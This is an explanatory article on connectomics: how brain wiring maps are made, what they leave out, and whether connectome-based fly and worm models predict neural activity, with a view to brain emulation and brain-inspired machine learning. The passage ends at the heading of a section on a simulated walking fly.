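# Does connectomics mainly advance brain emulation or brain-inspired machine learning?

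## What does a connectome record, and what does it leave out?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal to each other. Connectomics is the imaging, tracing and analysis used to make and apply these maps. The field began in 1986 with the wiring of a worm that has 302 neurons, mapped at the Cambridge laboratory now known as MRC LMB. In September 2026, the same laboratory helped publish the largest whole-brain map so far, which has 166,700 neurons according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

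Neuroscientists mostly want connectomes so they can work out how circuits produce behaviour. There are also hopes of using them for brain emulation, which means running a mapped brain as a program, and for brain-inspired machine learning, which uses findings about brains to design better artificial systems. Some people who follow the field fear that work towards emulation will end up delivering brain-inspired machine learning. How reasonable these hopes are depends on what a connectome contains, and it leaves out much of what is in a brain.

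### From tissue to map

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells through its branches. When the combined effect of these signals passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels down a long branch called the axon to synapses, where the neuron connects to other neurons. At a chemical synapse, the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a molecule that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current passes directly between the cells through channels that join them.

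Mapping these contacts requires a dead animal. Technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, which they photograph with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project did this for one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A machine cut 27,972 sections over 12 days while people watched it in shifts around the clock so they could stop it before it lost several sections in a row. Five automated microscopes then took about six months to photograph the sections, producing two petabytes of images.

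Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional block and identifies which parts belong to the same cell. A flood-filling network starts from a single pixel and finds all the others in the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Other networks detect the boundaries between cells, and another marks the synapses. In the mouse sample, about 96% of the synapses it marked were real, and it found about 89% of those that human annotators had found.

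The tracing programs sometimes break one neuron into pieces (a split) or join two neurons together (a merge), and people have to find and fix both kinds of error. This proofreading is the slowest part of the work. It took about 33 person-years for FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain that Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published as *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, and about 44 for the male fly. Mouse neurons are much harder to proofread. A single mouse axon needs between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take from a day to more than two weeks. By the 2025 release, Bae and colleagues had separated 84,035 neurons from one another, but only 1,433 of them had proofread axons.

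A "complete" connectome includes every neuron but not every synapse. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the FlyWire brain. Nearly 94% of the sending sides belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sides do, because most of those are on fine twigs that no one has reattached. Raising that figure to 50% would require proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes a second female fly, in which 18% of synapses have an identified cell on both sides. These gaps are less damaging than they sound because fly neurons usually connect through several synapses at once. Dorkenwald and colleagues showed that their tracing catches nearly all connections of ten or more synapses, so the missing connections are the weak ones.

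An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details much closer than 200 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing fine branches. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by using a swellable polymer to enlarge the tissue up to twenty times. Electron microscopes give only grey images, whereas fluorescent dyes on expanded tissue can also light up chosen proteins, such as receptors (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*). The research organisation E11 Bio uses this labelling to give each neuron its own combination of proteins, a "barcode" that lets software match distant fragments of one cell.

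### The connectome matrix

Once the neurons and synapses have been mapped, analysts can reduce the map to a table of numbers. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) gives the usual form, a matrix A whose entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons have no synapses between them. In a signed matrix, excitatory connections are positive and inhibitory ones are negative.

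Whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory is inferred. For FlyWire, a program estimates which of six neurotransmitters each synapse releases from its electron microscope image. The team then assumes that a neuron uses one transmitter at all its outputs, although some fly neurons are known exceptions, and that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. Analysts usually also drop the weakest connections, which are the most likely to be errors. FlyWire's standard cut-off is five synapses.

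A circuit of three neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose neuron 1 releases acetylcholine and makes 12 synapses onto neuron 2 and 6 onto neuron 3. Neuron 2, also excitatory, makes 20 synapses onto neuron 3 and 3 onto neuron 1. Neuron 3 releases GABA and makes 8 synapses onto neuron 2. The cut-off deletes the 3 synapses from neuron 2 to neuron 1, and the rest give this matrix:

| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 |
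|---|---|---|---|
| **to 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to 2** | 12 | 0 | −8 |
| **to 3** | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Each column holds one neuron's outputs and each row one neuron's inputs, so A_21 is 12 and A_23 is −8. (Some authors index the other way round. In *Flow-Based Network Analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* (2016), A_ij counts synapses from i to j.)

Running the matrix as a program requires adding a rule. For example, each neuron can be either on (1) or off (0). A neuron's input is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the sender's state, and the neuron switches on at the next step if this input reaches a firing threshold. If only neuron 1 is on at the start, the three inputs are 0, 12 and 6.

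With a threshold of 5, neurons 2 and 3 both fire after neuron 1. At the next step neuron 2 receives −8 and neuron 3 receives 20, so only neuron 3 fires, and then the circuit falls silent. With a threshold of 10, neuron 2 fires alone, then neuron 3 alone, then nothing. With a threshold of 15, no neuron fires after neuron 1. All three runs use the same wiring and differ only in the threshold, which the matrix does not record.

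### The main datasets

Dorkenwald and colleagues reserve the word "connectome" for a whole nervous system, or at least a whole brain. Common usage also includes samples of larger brains.

The map of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is old but still not fully settled. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) uses a reconstruction with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, while *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* (2020) starts from one with 20,589 chemical synapses. The original map combined data from several animals, and *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* (2023) notes a growing concern that the wiring differs from worm to worm.

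The largest complete maps are of flies. FlyWire covers the brain of one female. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the male map, usually called MaleCNS, as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It adds the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings. Researchers can therefore trace a signal's path from the eye to a motor neuron in a single animal, and connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

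Mammalian connectomes cover only fragments of the brain. The human fragment is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) mapped it in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (2024) describes it as half the size of a grain of rice. The mouse sample is the only one in the table that comes with recordings of neural activity. Before the animal died, Bae and colleagues recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while it watched films, so many cells have both a wiring diagram and a record of their activity.

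| Dataset | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986, later revised | 302 | 6,393 or 20,589 chemical, by reconstruction | *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*; *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction* |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 500,000 | MRC LMB; Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| FlyWire, adult female fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million between identified neurons | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
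| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | about 16,000 | 150 million | Google Research |
| MICrONS, mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2025 | 84,035 individually separated | 524 million | Bae and colleagues |
| Female fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 155,916, some only roughly proofread | on the order of 100 million | *Distributed control circuits* |
| MaleCNS, male fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million | MRC LMB; Januszewski and Jain |

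The mouse sample holds about four times as many synapses as the whole male fly, but it is a block cut from a larger brain. Axons run off its edges, and many small branches inside it have not been matched to a neuron. Bae and colleagues followed one fully proofread neuron to its 1,412 output synapses and found that a quarter of them landed on fragments with no known cell body. A fly map has far fewer cut axons and unmatched branches, which is one reason most attempts to simulate a brain from its wiring use flies.

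The next whole brain to be mapped is likely to be that of a larval zebrafish. Januszewski and Jain describe a forthcoming map that includes the molecular types of neurons, and a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from the same fish.

### What the wiring omits

The synapse counts in the matrix only approximate the strength of connections. According to Mineault, the matrix omits the current that a synapse passes, its delay, and the electrical properties of the receiving neuron. In simulations of the fly brain, ten synapses generally have ten times the effect of one. Dorkenwald and colleagues, whose map those simulations use, warn that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, and that inhibition in some fly neurons works by shunting current away, which subtracting inhibition from excitation does not capture.

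The neuron's own properties matter just as much, like the firing threshold in the three-neuron circuit. A real neuron also has a resistance, a capacitance and dozens of kinds of ion channel, the pores that shape its electrical response, in proportions that vary between cells. The fly's visual neuron CT1 sends signals to 6,399 others, and parts of such a large cell can work somewhat independently, but the matrix gives it only one row and one column. An analyst could split CT1 into many smaller units, because the images show where on the cell each synapse sits. But the images contain very little information about receptors and ion channels.

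Connectomes also leave out whole classes of signal. Gap junctions appear in the worm's connectome but not in FlyWire, whose images are too coarse to identify them. Neuropeptides and monoamines such as dopamine can drift through the tissue and act on cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016) had to use data on which cells express the genes for making and receiving monoamines to map those signals in the worm. Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, are mostly left out as well. They make up an estimated 13% of cell bodies in the fly brain, where proofreaders have corrected the reconstructions of only a few, and they outnumber neurons two to one in the human sample.

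Finally, a connectome leaves out change over time. FlyWire shows the brain of one seven-day-old female fly as it was when she died. Animals learn through plasticity, the change in synapses and neurons with experience, and a single snapshot records the result of that change but not the rule behind it. This may not matter much for much of the fly brain, because the strong connections are similar from one fly to the next. The mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, is an exception because its main neurons vary considerably between individuals. Some of that variation could come from what each fly learned, but genes, chance in development and reconstruction errors also produce differences, and the maps alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Mineault expects the gap to be wider in mammals, because learning shapes the mammalian cortex more than the fly brain.

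Nobody yet knows which of these details a working copy of a brain could do without. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) treat this as a question that only experiments can settle, by building models with and without a given detail. Scanning, which includes preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue, provides the wiring and sometimes the molecules. Researchers must then use neural modelling to add the rules by which neurons and synapses respond and change before they can run the scan as a simulation.

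### Two uses and two tests

A brain emulation is a simulation intended to reproduce what a particular brain, or a typical brain of a species, does. Zanichelli and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an emulation must also produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a mere simulation. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write in that person's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, its answer will probably be made up. Schons lists the necessary parts of an emulation as a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these parts.

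Brain-inspired machine learning covers artificial learning systems whose design borrows from findings about brains. It needs less information from the map than emulation does. The fly's compound eye feeds a grid of repeated small circuits, which Mineault thinks looks much like a convolutional network, a program that applies one small filter across an image. An engineer can copy this arrangement, let training set the connection strengths, and ignore neuropeptides. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team worked on the male fly map, was referring to this kind of borrowing when he told Live Science that the fly's architecture "could suggest principles for designing more efficient artificial systems" (*New map of a male fly central nervous system*, 2026).

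The two aims differ, so they need different evidence of progress. An emulation has to predict something its makers did not use to build it. Zanichelli and colleagues propose comparing the model with recordings of neural activity that were not used to fit it, and placing it in a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the animal. They also want to see the model respond correctly when an experimenter switches chosen neurons on or off, because many different settings of the model often fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well. In the three-neuron circuit, for example, someone who recorded only neuron 1 could not tell the three thresholds apart.

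It is easy to read too much into behaviour in a virtual body. After the release of MaleCNS, people posted videos of its wiring playing the games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects whose source code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber project's developer said that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. Some projects had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which in Mineault's view left the connectome "beside the point".

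In machine learning, a network with a fly's wiring can learn to play a game without the wiring having helped, because training can get many kinds of network to do the same task. A fair test compares it with control networks that have the same size, number of connections and training, but with which neurons connect to which shuffled. If the shuffled networks learn just as well, the biology contributed nothing beyond the number of connections. Better performance than the controls would show that the wiring is useful for that task. Connectomics would have advanced machine learning in practice only if the people who build widely used systems also changed their methods because of it.

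## Can a wiring diagram predict what neurons do?

The three-neuron circuit behaved differently at each firing threshold, and its matrix did not give the threshold. Simulating a whole connectome raises the same problem for thousands of neurons. Two papers address it in the fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) gave every neuron in the brain the same electrical properties and tested whether the right neurons fired. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled part of the visual system and used machine learning to find properties that let the model detect motion. Both models matched much of what experimenters have measured in flies, but both needed information that a connectome does not contain.

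### The same properties for every neuron

Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is among the simplest models of a cell that spikes. Input raises or lowers its voltage, which leaks back to a resting level when the input stops and resets after each spike. Between spikes, two equations describe neuron i:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

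dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is the resting level, −52 millivolts. The input still acting on the neuron is g_i. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage follows the input, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. The neuron spikes at −45 millivolts, returns to −52 and then cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect other neurons. When a spike from neuron j arrives, it adds this weight to g_i:

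weight = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign depends on neuron j's predicted neurotransmitter, as in the signed matrix. The model also treats dopamine and serotonin as excitatory, although their real effects are more complicated.

A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold 7 millivolts above rest. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, a single spike raises the voltage by at most about 16% of its weight. One spike would therefore have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Spikes arriving through weaker connections have to add up over time. For example, a partner that fires 100 times a second can bring a neuron to threshold through about 50 synapses.

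All of these constants are the same for every neuron, and all but the 0.275 millivolts come from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues chose that value so that a motor neuron called MN9 would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. They tuned nothing else in the model.

No neuron in the simulated brain fires without input, so in each experiment the team made chosen neurons fire at random times but at a set average rate, and recorded which others responded. They ran each experiment 30 times for one simulated second. A run took about five minutes on a single processor thread, so the model needs little computing power.

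### Feeding and grooming

The team started with feeding because the FlyWire brain contains the whole path from taste to movement. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts its largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 every time. Stimulating the sugar neurons on one side had more effect on the MN9 of the opposite side, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

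When the sugar neurons fired at 10 spikes a second, they activated only 45 of the model's 127,400 neurons. At 200 spikes a second, they activated 455. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9. The model was less accurate at identifying which types are necessary. Flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar, but only three of those five lowered MN9's firing by more than the team's cut-off of 20% when silenced in the model.

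Some predictions concerned things that nobody had measured. Taste neurons called Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model, they inhibited MN9, but not enough to stop it from responding to a strong sugar signal. Neurons that detect bitter tastes could stop that response. The team tested this with optogenetics, which uses genes for light-sensitive proteins to switch chosen neurons on or off with light. Activating the Ir94e neurons reduced proboscis extension to weak sugar water but did not prevent the response to a strong solution. Activating the bitter neurons prevented the response to both solutions.

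The model also suggested that the pathways for sugar and water overlap. At stimulation levels that produced the same MN9 firing, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, with 250 in common. In real flies, silencing the sugar neurons made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. The team then silenced six neurons in flies that the model needed for its response to water, and five of them affected the flies' response. Of five water-responsive neurons that the model did not need, four also made no difference when silenced in flies.

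A second circuit makes the fly groom its antennae when sensory neurons in them detect movement. Two groups of these neurons connect to a cell called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate aBN1. In the model only the first group did so strongly, and the team found the same in living flies with calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. This may be because the second group also excites three neurons that probably inhibit aBN1. When the team silenced those three in the model, the second group could activate aBN1, but they had not yet tried this in flies. Simulating the whole map still predicted aBN1's response better than counting its direct connections did. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues have since mapped how touch neurons from the head's bristles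 connect to grooming circuits (*A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, 2026), so modellers have many more routes of this kind to try.

### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% of them agreed with experiment. Most of the 164 come from a single screen. The team activated 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of real flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis segment lifted. They compared this with whether MN9 fired in the model when the same neurons fired 50 times a second:

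| | Segment lifted in flies | Segment did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| **MN9 fired in the model** | 10 | 1 |
| **MN9 stayed silent in the model** | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 of the types had no effect in flies, so always guessing "no effect" would have scored 87%. The top row is better evidence, because 10 of the 11 types the model picked out did lift the segment, while only 13% of all the types could.

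Shiu and colleagues report that excluding the screen leaves 58 predictions and lowers accuracy to 84%. That is still a good result for a model with one tuned number. But most of the predictions are simple, such as whether a neuron responds at all or whether silencing it weakens a movement. The researchers warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

The predictions did not depend much on the exact strength of the synapses. When the team raised or lowered the strength of 0.275 millivolts by 30% and adjusted the stimulation to compensate, 88% and 85% of the predictions held, respectively. With inhibition 50% weaker or stronger, 88% and 89% held. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits mattered more. If glutamate excites instead of inhibiting, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibit MN9 in the model, and the rate of false positives in the screen rises from 1% to 16%. Glutamate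 can do either in a fly, and nobody can yet tell from the images which it does at a given connection.

Two of the model's failures have likely explanations. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives feeding. In a living fly, Phantom may work by stopping Scapula's inhibition, but in the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The other failure involves Usnea, a neuron that is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the team knocked down a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced. Usnea probably communicates partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

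Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly wherever neurons are under constant inhibition or rely heavily on signals outside synapses. Feeding and antennal grooming are favourable cases because they have known inputs and outputs with only a few steps between them, so the 91% figure does not estimate how well the model would do for the rest of the brain.

To test whether the measured wiring mattered, the team also shuffled the connection weights at random. Only one of 100 shuffled simulations activated MN9 in response to sugar, so having the same mix of weights is not enough. However, the shuffle changed both how much input each neuron received and where most of it came from, so it cannot show which of these mattered. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) separates the two for the fly larva. It finds that the number of partners each neuron has and the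 weights of its connections account for the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go.

### Training the missing values

Lappalainen and colleagues searched for neuron properties that would make the circuit work. They modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which consists of hundreds of similar columns, each behind one facet of the eye. They used partial reconstructions to work out how 64 types of neuron connect, then repeated this pattern across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

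Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike. They release more or less neurotransmitter as their voltage changes, so the model uses a different equation:

T_i dv_i/dt = −v_i + V_i + Σ_j w_ij max(v_j, 0)

As before, v_i is the voltage of neuron i. V_i is its resting voltage, and T_i sets how quickly it responds. The last term adds up the input from every neuron j that connects to neuron i. A neuron whose voltage is below zero sends nothing. Each w_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, multiplied by a sign and by the strength of one synapse. The photoreceptors also receive light from a video.

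In the model, all neurons of the same type have the same resting level and response time, and all connections from one type to another have the same synapse strength. The model has 65 neuron types, counting the branches of the large neuron CT1 in two brain regions as separate types, and 604 kinds of connection. With two values for each type and one for each kind of connection, it has 734 values in total. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate more than a million.

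To find the 734 values, they trained the model on Sintel, a collection of naturalistic video sequences for testing computer vision programs. The photoreceptors receive the video, activity spreads through the circuit, and a small second network called a decoder estimates how each part of the image is moving. The decoder receives the neurons' activity at only one instant, so it cannot compare two frames, and the fly circuit has to detect the motion. The training program measures the error in the estimates and adjusts both the 734 values and the decoder to reduce it, without using any recordings from a fly.

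The team trained 50 models from different random starting points, because many settings might perform the task about equally well. They then compared the simulated neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to light or to dark. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the single model that was best at detecting motion was right for 30.

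The more demanding test involves T4 and T5 neurons. Real T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark edges, and each group has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The models reproduced the main pattern and correctly showed no direction preference in the neurons that feed into T4 and T5. As in experiments, the models' T4 neurons detected motion through quick excitation and delayed inhibition from neighbouring points. When the team silenced T4's inputs one type at a time, three of the four results they compared matched those in flies. Removing the fourth input, Mi4, made the response last longer in the model but not in flies.

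Lappalainen and colleagues then removed information from the model to see what each prediction required. Predicting whether a neuron prefers light or dark required only knowing which cell types connect and whether they excite or inhibit. Even models with random values did this well. Predicting how strongly a neuron distinguishes between directions required training and the connections between individual cells. Predicting its preferred direction as well required both of these plus the number of synapses and whether they excite or inhibit.

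### Why the wiring needed a task

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected to the draft abstract's claim that "only measurements of the connectivity" were enough to predict neural activity. Building the models had also required knowing what the circuit was for. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed and changed the sentence to refer to a "specified" computation.

Another referee asked what would happen if the team trained the models on a different task. The team trained some to preserve their input so that the decoder could reconstruct the video. These models predicted the neurons' activity no better than models with random values. Training helps, then, when the task resembles what the circuit does in the animal. Decades of research had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but for many other circuits, nobody could specify the task as confidently.

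Even with the right task, the models' predictions differed. The subtype T4c prefers upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion or no direction. The upward group had the lowest average error on the motion task, 5.297, against 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the third. The group with the lowest error was therefore the one that matched real flies, but the downward group's error was less than half a per cent higher.

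The first referee considered this a potentially serious limitation, since choosing the right group may take recordings that other circuits lack. Lappalainen and colleagues accepted that wiring and a task are unlikely in general to identify a single model, but argued that the method reduces a huge number of possibilities to a few that an experimenter can then tell apart. In the upward group, two neurons that inhibit T4c had the correct preferences, Mi4 for light and Mi9 for dark, while in the downward group these were swapped. Recording T4c alone would therefore also show which preferences Mi4 and Mi9 have.

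The referees also doubted that the method would work as well elsewhere, because the fly's visual system is so repetitive and its cell types are so well known. In response, Lappalainen and colleagues merged cell types. Treating all T4 neurons as one type and all T5 neurons as another did not make the predictions worse, but keeping only three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made them as poor as with random values. The method therefore needs a detailed list of cell types, at least for this circuit. Such lists now exist for the whole fly brain. The team estimated that a model of all its roughly 130,000 neurons would need about 17 billion values without the connectome, but only about 39,000 with the connectome and the roughly 4,200 known cell types.

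The models predicted T4 neurons better than T5 neurons, and in many of them T5 neurons responded to bright edges, which real ones do not. An analysis showed that the decoder relied mostly on T4. The referee suspected that training had got T4 right at the expense of T5, and the final report still asked for an explanation. If the suspicion is correct, a model can do its task well while many of its neurons behave wrongly, because the task does not need them.

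The 26 studies were also already published when the team built the models. The training did not use them, so the agreement is evidence, but a prediction about an unstudied neuron is a harder test. The models suggested that a neuron called TmY3 detects motion independently of T4 and T5. Two referees urged the team to check this in flies. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that they had no laboratory for such experiments, and that a colleague's unpublished recordings showed hints of motion sensitivity in TmY3. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, made similar predictions without training a model. Seung inferred from the connections of six other types of visual neuron that they detect the orientation of edges and contribute to the perception of shape, and left experimenters to test these predictions.

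### How much wiring leaves open

A wiring diagram or a task alone leaves a lot about a network's activity undetermined. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares networks trained on the same task to students who all solve a maths problem correctly by different methods. The networks reach the same score through very different internal activity. A fixed wiring diagram rules out many of these methods but can still allow more than one, as the three groups of T4c models show.

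Recordings can narrow the choice further. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many are needed by simulating two networks, a teacher that stands for the brain and a student with exactly the same connections. The student starts without the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gain (how steeply a neuron's output rises with its input) and bias (a constant push up or down). A training program adjusts these properties until some of the student's neurons match the same neurons in the teacher. The test is whether the student's other neurons, which the program never compared with the teacher, match as well.

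Given recordings from a small number of neurons, the student network predicted the activity of the rest well above chance. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar withheld the connectome, its predictions for unrecorded neurons failed. They got these results with several teacher networks, including two built from fly connectomes. One was based on a circuit that controls movement in the larva, and the other on a circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

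The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, rather than on the size of the network. If thousands of neurons rise and fall together in a few patterns, recording a few of them reveals a great deal about the others, but the student needs more recordings if the neurons vary more independently, even in a small network. This is encouraging for large brains, where no one can record every neuron, as long as the activity of interest is fairly simple.

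The theory can also estimate which neurons would be most informative to record. In the three-neuron circuit, after neuron 1 fires, neuron 2 fires once whether the threshold is 5 or 10, so recording neuron 2 cannot distinguish these two cases. Neuron 3 fires twice with a threshold of 5, once with 10 and never with 15. Someone who knew the wiring and recorded only neuron 3 could therefore work out which of the three thresholds was right, and then what neuron 2 had done.

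A real brain would be harder to predict than any of these teachers. The student had the teacher's exact connections and the same kind of equations, so only the values in those equations were missing. A connectome contains errors, and a model of a real brain may leave out neuropeptides or gap junctions, in which case better values cannot fully make up for the missing signals.

Lappalainen and colleagues used a similar test to ask whether sparse wiring, in which most pairs of neurons have no connection, makes prediction easier. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then copied which neurons were connected, but not how strongly, into new networks and trained those on the same task. When 10% of possible connections existed, the typical correlation between a neuron's activity in the original and the copy was 0.85, compared with 0.38 at 80%. If the copies also received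 rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

Brains are sparsely connected, so this suggests that connectomes should be quite informative. A referee raised two doubts. First, many neurons in a dense network have almost the same connections, so comparing neuron 50 in the original with neuron 50 in the copy may mean little, even if both networks work in the same way. Second, a copy that starts with roughly the right strengths already has much of the answer. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that biologists can also identify neurons by their shape and active genes, and they dropped the fully connected case, where connections cannot distinguish neurons. The second doubt still applies, so what the 0.9 can show about brains depends on how well synapse counts reflect real strengths.

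The same map also supports different answers about how far signals travel. Some analyses of the fly connectome found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily across the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) instead treated the wiring as a system of linear equations and found many small circuits that hardly affect one another. If so, stimulating one circuit should have little effect on neurons outside it. The paper concludes that researchers will have to stimulate neurons and measure the effects to find out which is right. Researchers have already done this on a large scale in the worm.

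### The worm's wiring and its activity

The worm should be the easiest animal to predict. It has very few neurons, researchers can recognise each one from animal to animal, and they have had a map of its wiring for four decades, although the first version had a major gap in the nerve cord along its belly. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described knowledge of the wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

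In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this directly by activating neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and using calcium imaging to see which others responded. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs among its 188 neurons, counting A's effect on B and B's effect on A separately. For these pairs, they measured whether the effect was excitatory or inhibitory, how strong it was and how it developed over time.

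The signals that Randi and colleagues measured differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. To find out why, they repeated measurements in mutant worms and found that part of the difference comes from extrasynaptic signalling. These signals do not follow the wiring, so even a better wiring diagram would leave them out.

Shiu and colleagues cite the worm atlas as a warning about their own model, and Usnea suggests that flies have the same problem. But the fly and worm tests were too different to show that wiring predicts activity in flies and not in worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied pathways, whereas Randi and colleagues measured the strength and timing of signals between thousands of pairs of neurons, many of which have no direct connection. The fly model might do much worse on a test like that, and a worm model might do well if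 it only had to predict which neurons start a particular movement.

Later work on the worm has not closed the gap. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* used a simulation based on the wiring to find groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. These groups differed meaningfully from the six communities that other researchers had found in the atlas by grouping neurons according to the signals between them. This may be partly because the simulation has no extrasynaptic signalling. However, the paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the two datasets do not contain the same neurons (the atlas includes 20 from the worm's throat that the wiring data leave out).

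*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, models only a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn, measured how far the others moved from their resting activity, and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements of the same neurons. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state in which the forward neurons were more active than the reversal neurons, in line with an earlier study's finding that the worm's network favours forward movement. Stimulating neurons one by one is the kind of test that Zanichelli and colleagues want for emulations, but a model of a few neurons that control crawling is still far from predicting the activity of the whole worm.

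## Do simulated flies with bodies show that emulation works?

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has no body, so no proboscis moves when its motor neuron MN9 fires, and its output never changes its sensory input. In a living animal every movement changes the next sensation, so a test of a whole brain eventually needs a body. Several groups built simulated flies with bodies in 2026, and some of them move very much like real flies. Lifelike movement is weaker evidence for emulation than it seems, because a trained controller can make a body walk even with the wrong brain attached. Simulations without trained parts are more informative, and so far they have reproduced some reflexes and commands but not coordinated walking or stable flight.

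### Eon's walking fly

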